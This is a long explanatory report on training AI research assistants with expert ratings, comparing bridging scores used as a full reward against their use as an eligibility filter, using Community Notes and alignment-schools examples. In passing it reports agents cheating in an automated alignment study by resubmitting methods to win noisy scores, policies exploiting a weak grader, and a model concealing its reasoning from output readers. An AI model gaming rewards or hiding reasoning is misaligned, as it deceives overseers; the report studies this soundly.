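# Cross-school endorsement as a filter, not the full training reward, for AI alignment research

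## Expert ratings as a training signal, and what cross-school endorsement measures

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems far more capable than today's. AI systems now do some of this research, and to train them for it, developers need a signal of what good research is. A computer can supply that signal for some tasks, but for others the best available signal is expert opinion. Alignment experts disagree about what good work looks like, and the divisions between them are often stable.

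One proposed remedy rewards an AI system for work that rival groups of experts all judge sound. A variant uses that shared judgement only as a filter, and ranks the work that passes by some other score. The two may differ in how easily one group of experts can steer the training, and in whether work that settles a dispute or divides the experts still gets any reward.

### Research that a benchmark can score

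*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task).

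Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up and spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and scored how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero, and they disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark for each failure was hidden from them.

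Chen and colleagues found that the best methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. On the hidden benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose their own methods, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. They also excluded 2.4 percent of the 1,601 monitored runs because agents had cheated, in some cases by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

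Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. They left out problems such as scalable oversight, the question of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, sorts such cases by how people can evaluate the work. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up or down, as in the Anthropic study. A good deal more resembles ordinary science, where experiments and predictions gradually expose bad ideas. He calls the remainder conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Examples are accounts of how an AI system might come to seek power, critiques of safety methods that nobody can yet test, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest to evaluate, because disagreements last a very long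 time in comparable fields such as philosophy and futurism. He is fairly hopeful about evaluating the other two kinds, and thinks that AI systems good at experiments could help test ways of supervising conceptual work.

The boundary is less clear than the sorting suggests. A falling score on a deception benchmark is a fact, but somebody still has to judge the conceptual question of whether it means a more capable model will be honest.

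### Training on ratings

Where no benchmark exists, developers can train on people's ratings instead. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, did so for research ideas in general, and their procedure shows one full pass:

1. **Drafts.** Five language models wrote 2,000 research ideas in answer to 400 real requests.
2. **Ratings.** Two doctoral researchers and three language models each rated the ideas. The humans used a five-point scale from −2 to 2.
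3. **Reward model.** For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict that rater's scores. Such a reward model can score new ideas that the rater has never seen.
4. **Reward.** The model in training, known as the policy, wrote eight new ideas per request, and the reward model scored them. Another model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, so that polish alone would not pay. Gu and colleagues subtracted penalties for faults such as unsupported claims.
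5. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusted the policy to make the higher-scoring ideas of each group more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Then the policy wrote again, with no further work from the raters.

One of the two doctoral researchers preferred the resulting ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17. This is weak evidence of improvement because there were so few comparisons.

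Experts' time is the limiting resource. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) avoided much of the need for it by having language models extract marking criteria from documents that experts had already written. The nearest precedent in alignment research is *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), which trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for a first experiment, given about 300 real proposals from alignment fellowships. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert.

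When the weaker model graded its own kind of work, the expert's score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, while the policy kept learning to score well with the grader. At best, training with this grader produced 39 percent of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Ye and Benton recovered the whole improvement by repeatedly retraining the grader on fresh, detailed expert feedback, using a tenth as many expert judgements as direct training.

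Ye and Benton could see the decline because they had a better judge to consult. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what happens when there is none. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and it does not require an AI system that deliberately sabotages anything. Training on approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, because only those lower the reward. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated in the reviewers' blind spots.

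More papers do not help much if their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rest on the same unexamined assumption. Counting them as ten independent results would produce unwarranted confidence. Agents that learned from one reward model would also share its biases. Later experiments catch such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the correction might not come until after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

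This argument is about where errors will collect and gives no estimate of how many there will be. It is still a reason to want reviewers who disagree, because an error that one group habitually overlooks may be obvious to another. But errors that every group overlooks would survive, and Bowkis and colleagues list biases common to human reviewers among the sources of correlated error.

### Three schools

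In this report, a school is a group of alignment researchers who share assumptions about the problem and so tend to rate work similarly. Three schools are easy to recognise.

The empirical school works on existing models. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the job as developing methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and testing whether it stays that way across many circumstances. Researchers in this school don't necessarily think the problem is nearly solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

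Interpretability researchers study the internal activity that produces a model's answers. They object that purely behavioural testing depends on what a model writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so a reader of its outputs may catch less. Sceptics of the school can point out that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that attempts to use the maps, for example in lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods (Astral Codex Ten, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*). In response, Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which experiments can show progress (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision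 for Interpretability*), and Lindsey describes a similar turn at Anthropic.

The theory of agency, or agent foundations, is the furthest from the other two. Participants in *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a discussion among its researchers, define it roughly as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes working days spent reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, building one to see what happens could be fatal, and Altair thinks present models do not display the phenomenon being studied. Alan Turing similarly worked out the theory of computation without running experiments. Altair grants that experiments on present models can be useful to other researchers, who have different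 questions. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a sympathetic essay, criticizes machine learning more sharply, describing much of it as merely following empirical gradients towards capable systems.

A long comment under Altair's essay replies from the empirical side. The commenter argues that humans and current models are both agents to some degree, and sees little reason to trust a theory of agency about superhuman systems if it doesn't explain anything about either. Much of the disagreement is about how far evidence from current models applies to much stronger ones. Two careful reviewers who differ on that can accept every number in the same experiment and still disagree about whether its conclusion follows.

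No one seems to have measured how tightly alignment researchers cluster into these groups, but the TIGER data show an example of clustering among raters. A reward model trained on the first doctoral researcher's ratings ordered pairs of ideas as the second researcher did 74.6 percent of the time, not far below the 80.0 percent for a model trained on the second researcher's own ratings. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched the second researcher's order 45.8 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Haiku and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were almost interchangeable as raters. Part of the gap between humans and language models may reflect the rating forms, since the models scored six qualities separately (two of them for novelty) and the humans gave one overall rating. Still, a plain average of all five raters would lean towards the language models because they made up three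 of the five.

### The bridging score

Cross-school endorsement is an attempt to stop the largest school from setting the standard. Each rater answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a piece of work is sound, and e_k is the average answer in school k. The bridging score, B, is one number that is high only if schools that usually disagree all endorse the work. The simplest version takes the lowest school average:

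B = min(e_1, e_2, …, e_K)

Another version multiplies the averages together. Two invented drafts show how the formulas behave:

| | Empirical | Interpretability | Theory | Plain average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Draft 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The two drafts have the same plain average, but Draft 2 scores higher on both bridging formulas. With the product, however, high ratings from some schools can offset a low rating from another. If the empirical and interpretability schools gave Draft 1 full marks, its product would rise to 0.30 and exceed Draft 2's, even with the theorists' ratings unchanged. Its lowest school average would still be 0.30, half of Draft 2's.

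Endorsement measures only whether the work is sound. A theorist may accept that an experiment was well run and still think it a waste of time, so raters need a separate question about how valuable the work is.

Both formulas need someone to assign raters to schools beforehand. Twitter, now X, found a way round this for Birdwatch, the crowd fact-checking system that became Community Notes. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user u gives to note n as

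rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of all users to call notes helpful, and i_u is the user's leniency. The terms f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note as positions on a single axis, which the algorithm infers from the pattern of ratings without any information about politics. The product f_u·f_n raises the predicted rating if user and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The bridging score is i_n, the note's own helpfulness after the other terms are accounted for.

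If users at +1 like a note and users at −1 dislike it, a positive f_n explains that pattern completely, and i_n can stay near zero. If both sides like the note, f_n can't explain the ratings, because any value that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. Only a high i_n fits the ratings in that case.

A note that only one side has rated is harder to score, because either term could explain the approval. Wojcik and colleagues penalize large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so the model attributes most of the approval to f_n. Suppose the two terms together must add 0.5 to the prediction for users who are all at +1. The split with the smallest penalty puts about 0.42 into f_n and 0.08 into i_n. A high i_n therefore means approval that neither lenient raters nor a shared viewpoint can explain. On Birdwatch, a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to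 appear under a post.

The method worked for its original purpose. In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes picked by the algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes picked by a simple 84 percent supermajority, the figure was 22 percent. An April 2022 survey found an effect of about 26 percent for the algorithm. That survey used a looser cut-off and had no supermajority group for comparison, so the size of the algorithm's advantage is uncertain.

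Applying the formula to alignment research would take some care. Wojcik and colleagues fitted it to 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people, and even with that much data they used only one axis to avoid fitting noise. If three schools are placed on a single axis, the middle one gets a position near zero. Its f_u·f_n term is then also close to zero, so the model can't attribute that school's ratings to its viewpoint. With a few dozen experts who know which school they belong to, taking the lowest of the schools' average ratings is cruder but easier to trust.

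### Reward or entry requirement

Given a bridging score, a developer can use it in two ways. It can be the reward itself:

reward = B

Or it can decide only which work is eligible, with a threshold τ and some other score S, such as a rating of how valuable the work is:

reward = S if B ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

If B is the lowest average and τ is 0.5, Draft 1 gets a reward of 0.30 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Draft 2 gets 0.60 under the first rule and the value S assigns it under the second. Raising the theorists' average from 0.6 to 0.9 would not increase Draft 2's reward under the second rule.

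No published trial appears to have used either rule on alignment research. Ye and Benton trained a model to plan alignment experiments, but used scores from a single artificial expert. Gu and colleagues had several raters and deliberately built a separate policy for each. Wojcik and colleagues combined opposing viewpoints into one score, but used it to choose fact-checking notes, not to train an AI system.

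## What happens when cross-school endorsement is the whole reward

The simplest way to use the bridging score is as the reward itself. When the score is the lowest school average, a model can earn more only by writing something that the least convinced school finds sounder. Greater enthusiasm from another school doesn't raise the reward. A school's size doesn't matter either, since each school contributes one average whether it has five researchers or fifty.

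Agreement between opponents is also evidence of quality. A school may approve of a paper because it supports the school's own assumptions, but this is a much less likely explanation when the school holds opposite assumptions. Rivals' different blind spots also make it less likely that they all miss the same mistake. If three schools each overlook a certain mistake 30 percent of the time, and do so independently, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. That figure rises towards 30 percent as their blind spots overlap, so the argument is weaker when the schools are more alike.

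Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the notes their algorithm selected on Birdwatch appealed across political lines. They surveyed Twitter users who had not written or rated any of the notes. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful. These shares were about 3 percentage points higher among Democrats and about 10 points higher among Republicans than for notes chosen by simpler methods. The gap between the parties was still about 30 points.

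The score can also help an AI system choose among its own drafts. In *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote 100 candidate notes for each misleading post by combining notes users had already proposed. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each candidate, and the Community Notes algorithm turned those predictions into a bridging score. De and colleagues discarded candidates with faults such as argumentative language and kept the highest-scoring one that remained.

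De and colleagues used predicted scores to pick the best of 100 AI-written drafts. Forty-two Americans, split equally between left and right, preferred the selected note to the best existing one 75.2 percent of the time, though this main test covered only posts for which the scoring model already predicted that the AI note would win. In a follow-up with 20 people, the selected note beat a randomly chosen AI draft 61.5 percent of the time, so selecting by predicted score improved on the model's writing alone. The study is still the closest thing to a real trial of optimising AI text for cross-group approval, but the optimisation was mild, since they only selected among drafts and never trained the writing model on the score.

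### The pull towards bland work

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose taking that further step with a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. The Community Notes formula would combine these predictions into the note's expected bridging score, i_n, which would be the core of the reward.

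They also warn that a model trained only to maximise this number would soon find a "safe, bland optimum". A note with an unusual angle or an awkward fact may lose some raters whom an inoffensive note would keep. Li and colleagues separately worry that if raters sometimes find false notes helpful, training will make the model better at writing such notes.

To counter blandness, they suggest an additional reward for novelty. A note could earn it through an unusual style, or through a framing or line of research that other notes had not explored, and the model could learn from the variety in human writing. This is a research proposal, with no formula for novelty and no experiment. In alignment research, a contested finding would still lose as much endorsement as before, while a survey could earn the novelty reward for an original structure without upsetting anyone.

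X has since opened Community Notes to AI writers, which gives some indirect evidence. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, submitted 1,614 notes from their own AI system and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They had prompted the system to write neutral, well-sourced notes but had not trained it on ratings. Raters who found fault with a note called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often than the human notes (15.4 against 22.3 percent). But they more often said the AI notes were not needed (36.6 against 25.7 percent), frequently because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion.

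Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, so they can give a pointless note a low rating. But endorsement of alignment research covers only soundness, so a pointless paper without errors would earn the full reward.

The AI notes also show that a reward equal to the lowest group average can barely reflect an improvement that other groups clearly notice. Li and Bakker fitted a model to 108,169 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that AI authorship raised the typical rating by about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only by about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, who were already the least satisfied group. The reward would therefore have risen only from roughly 0.73 to 0.74.

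There is evidence against the worst version of the worry, that writers can win agreement only by avoiding divisive subjects. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. On politics, it displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes and 5.7 percent of human notes. The news site Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes.

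Vagueness doesn't seem to help statements win agreement across groups, either. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used four datasets from Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. It scored each statement by the lower of two opposing groups' agreement rates and found no significant link between that score and ambiguity.

No one has reported training any of these writers for thousands of updates against a bridging score, so the results cannot rule out the outcome that Li and colleagues fear. They do suggest that, if that outcome occurred, a model trained this way might write clearly and precisely about things nobody disputes.

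### Controversial topics rank lower

An algorithm can disfavour controversy even when no writer adapts to it. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A naive version, which ranked all links together, raised the quality of the websites at the top of the list but could also push down links about controversial topics. Both effects occur because the algorithm favours links that opponents both value, and there are fewer of those on subjects that divide them.

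Community Notes shows a similar pattern. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.33 million notes and found that X had published 10.85 percent of them. X published 27.2 percent of notes about scams, which people on both sides recognise as harmful, compared with 7.4 percent for elections, 6.7 percent for immigration and 6.3 percent for Israel and Gaza. Worse notes on heated subjects could explain some of the difference, and Andreou and Sirivianos could assign only a fifth of the notes to a topic by keyword. But the rate for scams is about four times the rate for immigration, a large difference in the direction that Milli and colleagues' result would predict.

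How much a penalty on disputed topics affects training depends on whether the request or the model picks the topic. TIGER's training algorithm compared only ideas written for the same request. If the request fixes the topic, a penalty on the whole topic lowers all their rewards equally and cancels out, leaving only the differences among papers on that topic. If the model chooses the topic, it can get higher rewards by avoiding disputed ones. Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account, which for a filter could mean a separate threshold for each topic.

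An AI system that works on alignment for weeks at a time would presumably choose many of its own research questions. Whether we can learn much about far stronger models from experiments on today's is among the most important and most divisive questions in the field, so a system rewarded only for cross-school endorsement would do better to work on something else.

### Popularity is a different signal

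A developer could avoid the problem by rewarding popularity instead of agreement. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) also call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, but their feedback comes from citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from a pool of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They then trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper based on the titles and abstracts.

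Training raised the accuracy of the larger of their two main models on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6 percent. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was reversed. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, which were published after the period its training data covered. It also picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5 percent of pairs from a machine-learning conference.

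Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, which proposes a follow-up to a given paper. The Thinker wrote a group of ideas, the judge compared each pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained Thinker's ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5 percent of the time. The figure was 73.0 percent when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points. No one carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that language models' verdicts may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

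The study makes it more plausible that a reward model could learn to predict how researchers will receive a paper, though alignment has far fewer than 720,341 comparisons to learn from. But citation counts favour large schools because they add up citations from every school. Imagine a field with 100 empirical researchers, 20 interpretability researchers and 20 theorists. A tract that only 60 empirical researchers cite gets 60 citations. A result that 40 percent of each school cites gets 40 + 8 + 8 = 56. The tract gets more citations, but the lowest share of any school that cites it is 0 percent, compared with 40 percent for the result. Pairing papers from the same field doesn't remove this bias, because the schools belong to the same field.

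One advantage of citations is that a contested finding can still collect many of them, because researchers cite papers they disagree with. A reward based on popularity gives no school a veto, but a big school can capture it much more easily than a reward based on cross-school endorsement.

### Five imaginary papers

A worked example makes the trade-offs easier to compare. Imagine that an AI system has written these five papers:

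- The survey accurately summarises published methods for detecting deception in language models and claims nothing new.
- The contested true result argues from experiments that a way of making current models honest will also work on much stronger ones. It is right, but many theorists doubt that the conclusion follows.
- The one-school tract argues that testing a model's behaviour is all that alignment requires.
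- The solid result is a modest, well-tested improvement to a lie detector.
- The persuasive but wrong paper reports that a monitoring method catches hidden goals. The finding comes from a subtle error in the experiment, which most reviewers in every school miss.

Each school gives a paper an average endorsement, e, and an average quality score, q, for the work's value. The reward is the lowest of the three e values. The numbers below are in the order empirical, interpretability, theory.

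| Paper | Endorsement, e | Quality score, q | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Solid result | 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Contested true result | 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.55 |
| One-school tract | 0.95, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.98, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15 |

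Using cross-school endorsement as the whole reward handles the tract well. The tract comes last by a wide margin, even though the empirical school rates it higher than any other paper on both questions.

The survey ranks first even though no school rates its value above 0.30. The contested result is true, and the empirical school considers it extremely valuable, but it earns less than a paper that is false. A plain average of the endorsements would have given both papers 0.72. Using the lowest average ranks the false paper higher because the schools disagree about the true paper but all miss the flaw in the false one. Multiplying the endorsements instead of taking the lowest ranks all five papers in the same order.

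### Why training favours the survey

A ranking like this would do limited harm if a journal used it once, but training applies it repeatedly, and each round changes what the model writes next.

Many training algorithms, including the one Tong and colleagues used, compare each draft with the average of its group and favour those above it. If the five papers form one group, the average reward is 0.61. As the weaker papers disappear from the model's output, the average rises and the survey's rivals fall below it one after another:

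| Papers in the group | Average reward | Survey | Solid | Wrong | Contested | Tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.610 | +0.290 | +0.140 | +0.090 | −0.060 | −0.460 |
| Without the tract | 0.725 | +0.175 | +0.025 | −0.025 | −0.175 | |
| Survey and solid result | 0.825 | +0.075 | −0.075 | | | |

In the first round, training makes the false paper more likely and the contested true one less likely. By the last row, it also makes the solid result less likely, only because the survey scores higher.

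Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and this slows the process. In the standard form of the penalty, the best compromise gives each kind of paper a share proportional to

original share × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally writes all five kinds equally often and β is 0.1. After training, 72 percent of its papers would be surveys, 16 percent solid results, 10 percent persuasive but wrong papers and 2 percent contested true results. The tract would almost vanish. With β at 0.05, surveys would make up about 94 percent. A stronger penalty preserves more variety, but it does so by weakening everything the model learns from the reward, including the lesson about tracts.

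The drift doesn't correct itself as the work becomes repetitive. The tenth survey of the same literature is less useful than the first, but it can be just as sound. The reward therefore stays at 0.90 unless raters start marking repetitive work as unsound, which would be answering a different question from the one they were asked.

The same pressure applies to individual claims. Suppose the model deletes the conclusion about stronger systems from the contested paper and reports only the experiments. The theorists' endorsement might rise from 0.55 to 0.80. The interpretability school's endorsement would then be the lowest, so the reward would rise to 0.70. The model would gain 0.15 by removing the claim that made the paper important. Adding a bold recommendation to the survey might double its value to one school, but if it lowered another school's endorsement by 0.10, the reward would fall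 by 0.10 despite the extra value.

A developer might respond by asking the schools about value instead and using the lowest q as the reward. This would remove the preference for surveys, since the solid result would come first with 0.55 and the survey would drop to 0.30. However, the persuasive but wrong paper would come second with 0.50, and the contested true result would get only 0.10 because the theorists see little use in it.

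## Endorsement as a minimum threshold

Using endorsement only as a filter avoids that last result, because the theorists' low opinion of a paper's value can't disqualify it.

Suppose five researchers from each school read the contested true result. The theorists' answers on soundness might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, which average 0.55, the paper's bridging score. If the threshold τ is 0.5, the paper is eligible for reward. If τ is 0.6, it gets nothing, like the one-school tract with its score of 0.15. In the simplest version, every paper that passes earns the same amount.

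Since a near miss costs as much as a disaster, a lot depends on what the raters think they are answering.

### The wording of the question

If the question were "Is this paper right?", a theorist who thinks we can learn little about much stronger models from experiments on current ones would have to answer no, however careful the experiments. The theorists' average for the contested result might drop to 0.2, and a threshold low enough to admit it would exclude very little. Any higher threshold would admit only conclusions that every school already accepts.

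Asking "Is this paper sound?" allows a theorist to pass work whose conclusion they reject, but soundness is hard to judge separately from agreement. The theorists' complaint about the contested result is that its conclusion doesn't follow from its experiments, and most people would call that unsound. More specific questions help: Were the experiments or proofs done correctly, does the paper state the assumptions its conclusion depends on, and does the conclusion follow if those assumptions hold? A theorist could answer yes to all three and still reject the assumption that stronger systems will resemble today's.

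This wording has a loophole. The one-school tract could state the assumption that a model's behaviour reveals everything that matters about it, and its conclusion would then follow. To close the loophole, raters would need permission to fail a paper for an assumption that existing evidence contradicts. That would bring back some of the original dispute, which probably no wording can avoid entirely.

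Small differences in the wording of a question can change the answers substantially. In the April 2022 Birdwatch survey, Wojcik and colleagues asked people whether a misleading post was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.45 among people who saw the post alone and 0.29 among those who also saw a corrective note. The notes reduced agreement with the posts but had no significant effect on ratings of their accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept the correction but still call the post accurate because they feel it speaks to a larger truth. Alignment experts could easily call a flawed paper sound because it supports a general picture they believe, though they may be more careful than Twitter users. Asking separately about the experiments, assumptions and inference makes that harder.

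The schools also need to use the scale in the same way. If theorists mark more strictly than everyone else, their average will usually be the lowest, and their strictness will determine which papers pass. The Birdwatch formula corrects for this by estimating each rater's leniency and subtracting it. With a small panel, it is easier to describe the points on the scale in words, so that 0.5 means, say, "there are flaws, but the main result probably stands." All schools can then discuss a threshold of 0.5 in the same terms.

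### Approval or the absence of a serious objection

Requiring every school's approval is demanding, and engineers have long used a weaker requirement. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, makes decisions by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains the idea with a working group choosing between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, then format B. Several people object to A, and even more object to B. The group seems deadlocked, but only because the chair was looking for agreement. A better question is "Can anyone not live with choice A?", followed by a request for reasons.

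The group then has to answer each objection, but it doesn't have to accommodate them. Once the group has properly considered a problem and decided it isn't serious enough to stop the work, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy, so one person can't block a decision by repeating "No!" But if five people warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody replies, there is no consensus, even with a hundred people in favour. The chair can go ahead if an objector recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat a point the group has already answered.

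A filter for alignment research could work the same way and pass a paper unless a rater names a serious flaw that survives a reply. This could help stop the persuasive but wrong paper, whose averages are 0.70 or higher and barely affected by the few reviewers who catch its error. If one reviewer in ten would catch the error, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of 15 does, and under the objection rule one is enough to block the paper. The contested result would also have a better chance of passing, because its authors could answer the theorists by stating the disputed assumption openly.

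However, someone has to decide whether a reply is good enough. The IETF relies on the chair's technical judgement and allows appeals. In alignment research the chair would probably belong to one of the schools, which would matter in a dispute about whether evidence from current models carries over to future ones. The procedure is also slow. A reward model might learn to predict that theorists will object to a certain kind of inference, but it can't be relied on to judge new objections and replies thousands of times a day.

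A lack of objections is also weak evidence of quality. Resnick warns against treating a proposal as agreed when nobody objected but nobody was interested either, and a dull survey would do very well if the only test were whether anyone objected. People may also stop arguing because they are tired, which Resnick calls capitulation. An expert who reads dozens of AI-written papers a week is likely to do this. Two camps may also trade, each dropping its objections to the other's proposal.

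Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a partial version that needs no chair. Raters can mark a note as "Incorrect". If that mark is unexpectedly common among raters who were predicted not to use it, the note must reach a higher score, and a strong enough signal blocks it. An alignment filter could similarly require each school's approval but give extra weight to an error reported by someone who usually likes that kind of work. For example, it is hard to dismiss an empirical researcher as partisan for reporting a mistake in an empirical paper.

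### The rule on Community Notes

Under the basic rule, X shows a note only if its bridging score, i_n, exceeds 0.40 and its viewpoint factor, f_n, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The second condition excludes notes that appeal far more to one side than the other, even if their bridging score is high.

Wojcik and colleagues wanted a high threshold because they thought that showing a bad note would do more damage than withholding a good one. They also set a lower threshold. Notes that scored −0.08 or below got the label "not helpful", and notes between the two thresholds needed more ratings. A research filter could copy this. The developer could send a paper that scores just under τ to more raters instead of giving it no reward.

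By March 2025, X had added several conditions. A separate check by topic can hold a note back. A note that many raters on both sides dislike now gets the "not helpful" label directly. According to Community Notes, every note that reaches the threshold waits at least 30 minutes for further ratings. If a statistical model predicts that the note will lose its status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes longer.

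Copying the original system's rules for excluding raters would be risky. Birdwatch ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66 percent of the time. Together with a similar test for people who had written poor notes, this removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. That loss may be acceptable with thousands of raters, but in a school of a dozen theorists, the same rules could remove the people whose disagreement the filter is supposed to detect.

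Only about a tenth of Community Notes pass the endorsement threshold. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that this share has broadly declined since May 2024, and warns that note writers may leave if most of their notes fail. A high bar for AI-written research wouldn't discourage the AI system, but it might discourage the experts who read the failed papers. The larger drawback is the time those experts spend reading them.

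### Saving the raters' time

X's largest AI writer, the Community Writer, shows how much of that cost a developer can avoid. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in June 2026. First, a model predicted which posts were likely to get a successful note and usually dropped the others. Two versions of the language model Grok then researched the remaining posts and drafted notes. One of them had extra training on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. Another model picked the best of up to three drafts from each.

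Each draft then had to get past several "rejectors". One predicted whether raters would find the note helpful, another compared it with recent failures, and a third checked screenshots of the sources against any pictures or video in the post. People saw the note only after it passed these checks. Once it had three ratings, another model checked it every minute and withdrew it if it was unlikely to succeed.

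The largest feed contained 682,889 posts in those four weeks. The first model kept 116,649, the writers produced drafts for 76,787, and the rejectors let through notes on 8,981. Human raters therefore had to consider notes on only 1.3 percent of the original posts, and they approved notes on 946.

The Community Writer produced 41 percent of all notes proposed on X and 52 percent of those shown, but its notes received 22 percent of the ratings. It had nearly four times as many notes shown per rating as all other writers combined. The comparison is rough because Miller and colleagues did not control for which posts each writer worked on.

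Using models to screen drafts could save alignment researchers a lot of reading time. Suppose three researchers from each of three schools need an hour each to read a draft. A hundred drafts take 900 hours, and if ten pass, each success takes 90 hours. If models first discard 80 drafts, including two of the ten good ones, the experts spend 180 hours on eight successes, or 22.5 hours each. Because the lowest school average decides the outcome, the developer could also start with the school most likely to refuse, and stop if it does. A draft refused at that stage would take three hours of reading instead of nine.

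Screening can also reject good work. On the largest feed, 73.4 percent of the posts with a successful human note were available to the Community Writer, but only 55.8 percent passed the first model's screening, so that model rejected about a quarter of the available posts. For research, a random sample of rejected drafts should still go to the experts. Otherwise nobody would find out if the screening models always rejected a certain kind of good paper.

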